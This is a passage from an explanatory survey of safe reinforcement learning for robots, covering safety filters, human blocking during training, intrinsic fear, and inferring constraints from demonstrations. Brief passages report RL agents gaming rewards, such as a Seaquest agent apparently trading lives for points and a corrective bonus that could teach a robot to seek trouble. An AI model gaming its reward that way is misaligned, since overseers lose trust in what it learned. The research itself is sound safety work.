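A penalty for uncertainty can make a robot too cautious, and a bonus for exploration takes careful tuning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise both objections to earlier methods, including SOOPER, and propose a method that uses neither the penalty nor the bonus.

The robot randomly draws several complete models of its dynamics from its current statistical model, then looks for a policy that stays within a slightly tightened cost budget in every one of them. Suppose five models predict costs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8 for a policy, and the budget is 5. Plain domain randomisation would accept the policy because the average cost is 2.4, but the sampling-based method rejects it because the cost in the fifth model is over budget. As the robot collects data, the sampled models become more alike and the method rejects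 fewer good policies.

A constraint also replaces the exploration bonus. Each policy has to pass through states that are uncertain enough for the robot to learn from them. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does this, the robot uses it with no extra exploration.

The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. Suppose a random model has a 10% chance of being close for a single state variable. Then 29 samples give a 95% chance that at least one is close. If a model must be close for four such variables at once, its chance falls to 0.01%, and the same 95% chance requires about 30,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large, but found that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice. They report safe learning in simulation and on a real robot.

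This method also needs a safe start. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge "ill-posed", and they assume that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin under every model the designers initially consider possible.

### When the dynamics change

The methods so far assume that the robot's dynamics stay the same while it learns them, but a café floor may be dry on Monday and freshly waxed on Tuesday. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that face changes in friction, mass or gravity between episodes, with no sensor to measure them.

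They first train a set of neural networks, g_1 to g_k, that serve as building blocks for many different dynamics. The prediction for the next state is a weighted sum:

b_1 g_1(s, a) + b_2 g_2(s, a) + ... + b_k g_k(s, a)

While the robot operates, it repeatedly calculates the weights b that best fit its recent movements. This is quick because the networks stay fixed. The weights describe the current dynamics, and the policy receives them as an extra input.

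A safety filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield, predicts where several of the policy's possible actions would lead and rejects those that would bring the robot too close to danger. It sets its safety margin by conformal prediction, which bases the margin on the size of past prediction errors. With 19 recorded errors and an accepted failure rate of 10%, for example, the margin is the 18th smallest error. The shield uses a version that keeps adjusting the margin as conditions change.

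In simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the shield balanced reward and safety better than competing methods, including with hidden values absent from training. However, the theoretical limit on the robot's safety penalties depends on how accurate its predictions are. The predictions are likely to be least accurate just after a change, before the robot has moved enough to detect it.

The robot also has to be able to detect the change from harmless movements. It can detect a waxed floor from how far it slides when it brakes, but a thinner mug would move almost exactly like the old ones until it broke.

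### Dangers that nobody modelled

Simulators' predictions can differ only because of things that their designers chose to vary. Suppose eight simulators have different amounts of friction but all have a level floor. At the top of a real staircase, all eight predict that the robot will keep rolling as before. Because their predictions barely differ, SPiDR adds almost no penalty, even though the robot is about to fall. The safety proof by As and colleagues excludes such cases because it requires the real dynamics to be close to the simulated ones. It also requires the simulators' predictions to always differ by some minimum amount.

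Real data can fill some of these gaps. In SOOPER's simulated car task, the prior policy came from a simulator without tyre forces, and the car then learned to drive in an environment that had them. A world model trained on real failures can learn more of the physics that the designers left out. But the robot, or another one like it, first has to encounter a hazard the designers left out and record the result.

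Driving experience can't correct an omission from the cost function, just as practice couldn't teach the mopping robot to avoid short circuits. The race car's cost function covers only three tyres and the edge of the arena, so hitting a spectator's hand on the track would incur no penalty. The car might learn to steer around the hand because the impact slowed it down, but it would learn to avoid a cushion for the same reason.

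## A human who blocks dangerous actions during training

A person watching the race car could have stopped it before it hit a spectator's hand, even though its cost function did not penalize hitting hands. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether such supervision could let an agent learn from scratch without a single catastrophe.

"Trial without Error" used Atari video games, where a catastrophe hurts nobody. An action counted as catastrophic if the overseer considered it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a learner driving a car may go slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The overseer defines harm by choosing which actions to block, so nobody has to write a cost function.

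### Four hours of watching

The scheme works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The overseer looks at the game and the proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends the game a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
3. The system records the situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.
4. After about four hours, the researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict from these records what the overseer would block.
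5. The Blocker takes over for good.

Two of the researchers watched the game themselves, slowing it down so that they could react. The game then ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker monitoring it instead. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so they set the Blocker to step in even when its prediction was uncertain, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

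The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong didn't qualify, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
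| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | Over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

In Pong and Space Invaders, blocking prevented every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, blocking cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. Some deaths remained because the agent reached situations that the classifier misjudged, partly because of errors in the human labels. An early version of the classifier let through one death in every 500 frames, and the researchers reduced this to one in 10,000 by spending 20 minutes correcting its training data.

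The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when used with agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that zone is a strip of the screen, which a programmer could have specified as a position limit, like the 1-metre mark on the air-hockey table. Success in Pong is therefore weak evidence that a Blocker would work on dangers that are hard to specify.

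### Why the unprotected agent kept making the same mistake

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for each catastrophe but no blocking after the first few hours. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a whole game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight but never stopped having them.

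Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already explained how this can happen in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from a store of recent experience to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. If the store holds the last million steps, and an agent has 1,000 catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to avoid them, the store will contain no catastrophes by step 1,100,000. Training continues to change the network, but no examples remain to keep its estimates for dangerous actions low, so the agent eventually tries one again. Keeping all past experience only delays this, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the store.

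In a simple game, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher she stands, but falls off if she goes past the top edge. A DQN quickly learns to stay on the hill, but with further training it starts always moving uphill and walks off the edge. Lipton and colleagues compare the player to a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave.

Repeated violations don't prove forgetting, since an agent that sometimes acts at random will also make mistakes. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an agent without a safety filter reached a reasonable reward but continued to slip into lava throughout training. Saunders and colleagues separated the two causes in Pong by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was on:

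| | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in its actions | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| No randomness | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off the learning did. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The result with learning switched off may therefore depend on when the researchers froze the network, but the drift is good evidence of forgetting.

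### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of steps. They keep the states from just before each catastrophe permanently in a separate store of danger states. Half of the fear model's training examples come from this store, even after catastrophes become rare.

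The fear model changes the value that the DQN learns to predict for an action:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and max Q is the network's estimate for the best next action. F(s′) is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight given to that output. In the hill game λ was 40, so even a 10% chance of an imminent fall subtracted 4, while the player could earn at most 1 per turn.

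With intrinsic fear, every agent in the hill game stopped falling within 14 runs. Results in the Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less consistent. In Asteroids, the agent scored higher and died less often. In Freeway, it learned to cross the road, while an ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often as before, and Lipton and colleagues suspect it was trading lives for points.

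The fear model's warning also has to come early enough for the agent to avoid the danger. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, some fear models responded only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. Agents did better when the fear model marked states up to 20 moves before a fall as mildly dangerous.

Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. If ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 with the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games. With the hill game's λ of 40, the bound is 0.8, which is a weak guarantee because the average reward can't exceed 1.

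Researchers are still working on artificial fear. The agent in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) estimates its fear by recalling earlier interactions. A human overseer can prevent the first catastrophe, whereas a fear model like the one from 2016 can prevent only later ones because it has to learn from real catastrophes.

### What the overseer's time would cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as:

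C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166. Multiplying them gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was low because an untrained agent constantly attempts catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, teaching the classifier to recognize one strip of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

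Careful agents therefore take the most human time to supervise. Dangers that appear late in a task also add to that time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take a person a year or more.

They suggest making the agent look for catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, so that the examples come sooner. The agent could also call the overseer only in unfamiliar situations, which theorists have studied as learning with the option to ask for help. This saves time only if the agent recognises every new danger as unfamiliar.

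### People correcting real robot arms

Robot arms can now learn a task in so few steps that a person can watch all of the training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system, HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning). An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse (a 3D hand controller) whenever a correction seems useful.

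Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card or assembling parts of an IKEA shelf, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while fitting a timing belt took six. The robot then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. In the tasks for which Luo and colleagues show learning curves, the operator had stopped intervening by the end of training. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%.

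Corrections mattered most in delicate tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot flipped an object in a pan every time, but it inserted the memory card only 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. Corrections were impractical for knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, so the robot learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

Luo and colleagues intervened when the robot was heading for a state it could not recover from, but also when it was stuck, so the operator was only partly there to prevent damage. In tasks involving contact, the main protection was a low-level controller that limited the robot's commands so that even random actions would be safe enough. As with ATACOM, engineers had dealt with much of the physical danger before learning began.

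Later systems automate most of the corrections. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a module that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and steers it back towards a promising state. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, let the system learn when to use two kinds of automatic help while the robot itself is learning. Each study compared its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks:

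| Study | Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene* | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| *UniIntervene* | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *UniIntervene++* | HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| *UniIntervene++* | UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The two studies used partly different tasks, so their numbers are comparable only within each study. UniIntervene++ needed 29 to 131 minutes of training per task.

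The 0.77% figure counts only the steps in which a person controlled the robot and excludes time spent watching it. People stayed available to override the robot for safety, and did so mainly early in training, when it could still enter unsafe states. Automatic help controlled the robot in more than half of all training steps. Some of that help came from a program that planned movements from the estimated positions of objects. When the researchers removed this program in two tasks, success fell to zero in both.

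Deng and colleagues conclude that slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure, takes up most of human supervisors' effort. People still have to handle the rare unsafe cases, and according to the labour formula, a learned replacement would need the most watching in those cases.

### What a blocked agent learns

Suppose a supervisor catches the café robot's tray whenever the robot takes a corner too fast. The robot's data then contain the fast corner, a penalty and the slower movement that the supervisor substituted, but no broken mug. The robot can learn from these data where the supervisor steps in. It gets no penalty for bumping customers' ankles if the supervisor never notices. If the supervisor is nervous about a harmless doorway, the robot learns to avoid it and never finds out that it is safe.

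Interventions on robot arms are an even less direct sign of danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed, when the robot's latest action was usually no worse than at other times. Their corrections were often poor. Nothing could break in the simulation, so people supervising a real arm might step in for different reasons.

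Operators may also choose not to intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instructs them to let a robot that has gone badly off course continue until time runs out, provided it stays within its safety boundaries. The absence of a correction therefore doesn't show that the operator approved of the robot's actions.

Researchers disagree about how interventions should affect the robot's reward. *RLIF* (2023) derives the reward from the expert's decisions to intervene, and treats the start of each intervention as a bad result. Q-OIL adds a bonus to the human's corrective actions to encourage the robot to explore similar ones. It has to stop the bonus from spreading to the steps before the intervention, or the robot would learn to get into trouble so that someone would help. Either signal can improve performance, but neither distinguishes an intervention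 that stopped the robot from breaking something from one made because the robot was slow.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how well blocked agents avoid danger on their own. The agents played a game against an enemy snake, some with a shield, or safety filter. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers switched off the shield and ran the current policy for 1,000 games. Agents that had trained with the shield violated the safety rule more often than agents that had trained without it, even when each blocked action had carried a penalty of 100. This may be because the penalty was for actions that might lead to a violation later, which made the actual danger harder to identify. When the shield stayed on, all the agents did about equally well.

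*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that suddenly removing a shield leaves agents too reliant on it. It proposes gradually applying the shield less often so that the agent experiences some bad results itself. This is reasonable when a violation is unfortunate but not critical. With a robot near people, it would bring back the accidents the shield was meant to prevent.

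A block records a person's prediction of harm rather than what the action did, so it is also not grounded knowledge in the sense used here. The person may know from experience that mugs slide off trays, but the agent receives only a yes or a no. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could also explain what makes an action catastrophic, and that an agent with a good world model, built from safe experience, might recognise some catastrophic actions without trying them. The café robot could learn from safe trips how far a mug slides at each speed, but not what happens when a mug hits the floor.

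## Inferring forbidden states from human demonstrations

Supervising a robot takes hours of a person's attention, but people also avoid dangers when they aren't supervising one. Recordings of their ordinary movements contain some information about which places they stay out of. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed a way to infer forbidden states from such recordings and tested it on volunteers walking around an obstacle.

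This kind of problem is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual task of finding a policy from a reward and a constraint cost. Given a reward and someone's behaviour, the algorithm looks for the constraint that would explain why they passed up reward they could have had.

### A shortcut that nobody takes

Any set of recordings leaves out most of what people could safely have done. A robot that treated everything absent from them as forbidden would fit the data perfectly and could do nothing except copy. Scobee and Sastry therefore compare what people did with what they would probably have done if nothing were forbidden. They assume that people choose routes somewhat randomly, with a probability that rises with reward:

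P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

Here R(route) is the total reward of a route, and Z is the sum of e^R over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a café's staff can carry mugs from the dishwasher to the counter by three routes, and shorter routes have higher rewards. If one route is off limits, the probabilities of the other two rise by the same factor.

| Route | Reward | Nothing forbidden | Kitchen forbidden |
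|---|---|---|---|
| Across the kitchen | −1 | 60% | 0% |
| Along the aisle | −1.7 | 30% | 75% |
| Through the yard | −2.8 | 10% | 25% |

In all ten recorded trips, the staff use the aisle. If the kitchen were open to them, the probability that all ten trips would avoid it would be 0.4^10, or about 0.0001. For the yard, it would be 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Forbidding the kitchen therefore makes the ten recordings about 9,500 times more probable, while forbidding the yard makes them only about 2.9 times more probable. The trips are strong evidence that the kitchen is forbidden, but very weak evidence that the yard is.

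The method repeats this comparison:

1. Calculate how probable each route is under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate constraint, which may be a state, an action or a feature such as "wet floor", add up the probability of all the routes that include it.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in any demonstration.
4. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest total.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when another constraint would barely improve the fit.

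Choosing constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that a set chosen this way always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The figure of 0.0001 is the probability that all ten trips would avoid the kitchen if it were allowed, not the probability that it is allowed. If only one shortcut in a thousand is off limits, ten trips that avoid the kitchen put the odds that it is forbidden at about 9.5 to 1, which leaves roughly a one in ten chance that it is allowed. The method also assumes that all candidates are equally likely beforehand and that the demonstrations are independent. If all ten trips came from one waiter who always uses the aisle, they provide little more evidence than a single trip, which would avoid the kitchen 40% of the time even if it were allowed.

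### When to stop adding constraints

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted mix of routes is from the observed mix. When every demonstration follows the same route, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that route's predicted probability. In the café, it starts at −ln 0.30 = 1.20 and falls to −ln 0.75 = 0.29 once the kitchen is forbidden. Forbidding the yard as well would reduce it to 0.

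Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests. At that threshold, the café robot would also forbid the yard, because the second gain of 0.29 exceeds it, even though the yard may be safe. A single trip along the aisle would produce the same two prohibitions, because the measure ignores the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry chose the measure for that reason, but it makes small samples risky. In their simulated tests, a very low threshold with fewer than ten demonstrations produced a close fit and many false constraints. More demonstrations help because somebody eventually goes through the yard, and step 3 then permanently removes it from the list.

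Step 3 also makes the method fragile. If one staff member in a thousand runs across the kitchen without consequence, the robot can never infer that the kitchen is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

In the human experiment, the researchers first recorded people crossing an empty floor to learn how they walk when nothing is in the way. They used these recordings to learn a reward based on distance. Then they put an obstacle on the floor, recorded 16 volunteers walking from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and divided the floor into squares one foot (about 30 centimetres) wide. The algorithm had to infer from the paths alone which squares were forbidden.

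The method detected an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough to make the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false squares. Because the test used a single obstacle, it shows that the idea can work on real human movement but not how often it does.

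Nobody had to bump into the obstacle to produce this result, so this knowledge about danger is the easiest to obtain of any covered so far. But the recordings show only where people walked. A table, a hole and a square of fresh paint would all produce similar paths. The robot learns nothing about what would happen if it drove into the middle, so its knowledge isn't grounded by the working definition used here.

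### Dangers that tempt nobody

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, Scobee and Sastry gave their algorithm 100 demonstrations from agents travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. One of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm never found it, because an agent heading right along the bottom has almost no reason to move that way.

The method detects a danger only if the demonstrator would gain something by approaching it, so a robot with a different goal may meet dangers that the method missed. Café staff don't reach into the dishwasher mid-cycle, but they would gain nothing by doing so, and a constraint against it therefore barely changes the likelihood of the recordings. If a designer later rewards the robot for fast unloading, reaching in early becomes attractive, and the inferred constraints don't forbid it.

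### From grid squares to neural networks

An algorithm can list every candidate on a small grid, but not for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous numbers. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number near 1 for an allowed state and action and near 0 for a forbidden one.

A cartoon illustrates why it is useful to infer forbidden states from demonstrations. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the shorter one. The simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there takes the shorter bridge, and in the real world the lion eats the agent. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge, and from that detour a learner can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one.

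Training alternates between two stages. First, a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward that the current network allows. The second stage raises the network's output for what the expert did and lowers it for what the policy did. At the start, the policy takes the lion's bridge and the expert doesn't, so the output for that bridge falls and the next policy has to go elsewhere. The two adjustments cancel out when the policy and the expert behave alike. An extra term in training favours outputs near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

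In two of the tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant could earn more reward by running backwards, but a constraint barred them from crossing a certain line. The method reached the expert's level in both. Anwar and colleagues then gave the constraint inferred from Ant to an Ant with two of its four legs disabled and to a simple Point robot with a different reward. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the agents earned less reward than agents with no constraint.

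A line on the floor is easy to transfer because it's in the same place for every robot. For Point, the researchers also retrained the network using only Ant's position, since the rest of Ant's state describes a body that Point doesn't have. To do this, they had to know already that the danger depended on position rather than, say, how hard a foot came down.

### Drivers on German motorways

Researchers in this field often use recordings of real traffic. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) built a driving task from highD, a dataset of vehicle movements on German motorways. It scores methods on two limits, a speed of at most 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour) and a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars. A car travelling at 40 metres per second covers 20 metres in half a second, so a policy could satisfy both limits and still follow dangerously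 closely.

Traffic breaks two of the original method's assumptions. The first is that the result of each action is certain. The formula for route probabilities is exact only in that case, and other drivers are unpredictable. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses random environments, and notes that the drivers in highD also behave differently depending on their preferences. The second assumption is that demonstrators never break the rules. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which also uses highD, infers soft constraints, which allow some violations, like the café's budget for broken mugs.

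### Constraints from safe recordings alone

Learning constraints from safe demonstrations is often unsafe. To find out which high-reward behaviour the expert avoided, methods like that of Anwar and colleagues repeatedly train policies that try it, and without a simulator those policies would have to run on a real robot. Other methods avoid this by using a fixed set of recordings from less careful policies, but those policies had to violate the constraints to produce the recordings.

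In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate possible violations with a world model trained on the expert's movements. They randomly alter the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration, and the model predicts where each altered version would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of later reward. If an altered version would have earned more than the expert did, the constraint network learns to treat it as forbidden.

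If the expert found the best permitted route, every permitted alternative earns the same reward or less, so any route that earns more must break a rule. This proof justifies the method only if the expert is perfect and the predictions are exact. If a barista takes a wide turn because they are tired, the robot would mark the inside of the corner as dangerous. The predictions are also least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the altered actions lead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on these assumptions, and they treat higher reward as evidence of a violation rather than proof.

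In four simulated mazes, accuracy was measured as the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, divided by the total area that either covered. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, a competing method that also had access to recordings that might contain violations. In five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's, though they sometimes earned less reward. In BlockedAnt, a version of the Ant task, they still averaged about 15 unsafe steps per 1,000.

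### Judging whole trajectories

After a robot has acted, people can also say directly whether its behaviour was safe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), which learns a cost function from such judgements. The evaluator sees a recording of the robot's trajectory and labels the whole trajectory, or each segment, as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. This is less work than judging every moment, but RLSF then has to infer which moment was unsafe.

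RLSF gives every state in a segment the label of the whole segment and trains a classifier on these labels. A truly unsafe state appears only in unsafe segments, while a harmless one usually appears in both kinds. The classifier labels a state unsafe if that state appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose the café robot passes through a doorway on 80 trips and, on 50 of those trips, spills coffee later. The doorway's safe share is 30/80, or 0.375, so the robot wrongly learns that doorways are dangerous. Given enough data about every state, this error can only make the robot too careful. Chirra and colleagues prove that, in that case, a policy within budget under the learned cost is also within budget under the true cost. Shorter segments reduce the error but take more of the evaluator's time.

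To save time, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. In a comparison of ways to choose trajectories, this method needed about 1,950 trajectories on average. At ten seconds each, evaluating them would take about five and a half hours, a little more than the four hours the Pong overseer spent.

However, a script that already knew the true cost function, rather than a person, supplied all the labels. Chirra and colleagues note that human feedback would be noisier and that the method still needs testing with people. Labelling whole episodes was enough only in the simpler tasks. In the driving tasks and those with small obstacles, the script labelled every state. An untrained driver, for example, was so unsafe that every long segment would have counted as unsafe, leaving no safe segments for comparison.

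With those labels, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the reward of PPO-Lagrangian's best run, which used the true costs, in 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. The learned cost function also transferred between robots. Chirra and colleagues learned it from the Point robot, left out the measurements of Point's own motion, and used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch. In the goal-reaching task, Doggo earned less reward with the transferred costs than with the true ones (1.20 versus 1.45), but its average cost was also slightly lower.

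A labelled trajectory is a better record of danger than a blocked action because it includes what the action led to. But the robot has to do the unsafe thing before anyone can label the trajectory.

### What else keeps people away

Human demonstrations can leave out a state or action for many reasons besides danger. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Their method infers a constraint in both cases, but it can't distinguish the legal limit from the mechanical one, or either from a physical danger such as a cliff.

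A robot may not need to know why people avoid a state, as long as nothing changes. If it stays out of a kitchen, it is equally safe whether people avoid the kitchen because of a hot fryer or a strict chef. But if the chef was the reason, the robot will keep going around the kitchen after the chef leaves. The reason matters more when the robot has to break one rule to keep another. A driver will cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. A robot that has inferred a list of equally absolute prohibitions from drivers who never had to make that choice has no basis for choosing to cross the line.

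Recording more people on more errands removes some of the false constraints, because habits differ from person to person. If one waiter avoids the yard because he dislikes it, a colleague may go there to smoke, which shows that the yard is not forbidden. Constraints that come from laws and customs remain, because everyone follows them.

Careful people also make it hard to find where a danger begins. If staff always pass a metre from the fryer, their paths look the same whether it can burn someone at 10 centimetres or at 90. Inference methods assume that people take the shortest route the rules allow, so if staff stay a metre away, the boundary must be at a metre. Zhang and colleagues train their network with a term that discourages it from placing all of the expert's behaviour far inside the permitted area. If people keep their distance simply because they like more space, the assumption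 is wrong, and the robot learns their preference as a rule.

### A margin for another body

Even a perfect demonstrator's margin depends on how fast they can stop or turn. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, the inferred region is the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer have avoided failure. Control engineers call this the backward reachable tube, and it is larger than the set of states in which failure has already happened. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position from which hitting it is inevitable, so recordings of safe driving can't be used to tell the two sets apart.

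One test used a simulated car and a round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations each for an agile and a sluggish version of the car. The inferred forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and was clearly larger for the sluggish one.

A waiter walking towards a stairwell at 2 m/s who can decelerate at 4 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. A robot moving at the same speed needs two metres if it can decelerate at only 1 m/s² without tipping its tray. If the robot's safety filter intervenes only when the robot reaches the forbidden region inferred from the waiter, it will act half a metre from the stairs, which is too late. A robot that uses its own braking limit to plan how to stay out of that region will start slowing in time. A nimble robot that learned from a sluggish one would slow down two metres from the stairs, earlier than it needs to. Qadri and colleagues warn of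 this excess caution in particular.

For a robot with the same body as the demonstrator, the larger region is useful because it already accounts for stopping distances. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to train a control barrier function, which a safety filter can use to check actions. Keeping the same robot but changing its surroundings also avoids the problem. In *ILCL* (2025), a robot learned a rule in simulation about keeping stable contact, then applied it on real hardware to insert a peg into holes at new angles. The hardware test was qualitative and did not measure a success rate.

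To make constraints work for other bodies, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid, which should lie close to the obstacle itself. The rule about the stairs would then no longer include the waiter's stopping distance. But the method would also leave out any danger that only some bodies face. Waiters step over a loose cable all day, so the cable would be classed as safe, even though a robot on small wheels would catch on it. Recording more people would not fix this.

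## Robot arms taught with failures staged on purpose

Someone could teach the café robot about loose cables by driving it into one slowly, with an empty tray. This would be a staged failure, which people cause under controlled conditions that limit the damage, to give a robot examples of what can go wrong. Careful demonstrations contain no such examples, and a robot that collects them by itself may have to crash thousands of times, as the Carnegie Mellon drone did.

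Most of the experiments described here use robot arms. Researchers have made arms spill sweets, topple blocks and push objects into walls, then used the recordings to train systems that intervene before the same thing happens again.

### Safety critics that learn from recorded violations

Two methods from 2020 trained a safety critic, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. In both, the critic Q learns to satisfy this equation:

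Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the robot will take there. A run ends at its first violation, so the critic counts at most one violation. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens. A smaller γ gives less weight to later violations.

If γ is 0.9 and the café robot's tray is certain to tip two steps from now, the critic should output 0.81 now, 0.9 at the next step and 1 when the tray tips. If the chance of tipping is 50%, it should output 0.405 now. The estimates spread backwards from recorded violations, so a critic whose data contain none should learn to output 0 everywhere.

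In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) let a robot fail while it learned an easy task, then used the resulting critic to protect it while it learned a harder one. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If every sampled action exceeds the threshold, the robot takes the least risky one.

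The critic's estimates depend on what the robot does after each action. If wild movements follow a careful step in the training data, the critic will rate the careful step as dangerous too. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking risky actions.

The SQRL experiments all ran in simulation. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, roughly a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any competing method, though a policy without a critic became better at turning it. The proof that SQRL is safe assumes that the data from the first task cover every state and action the robot will meet in the second.

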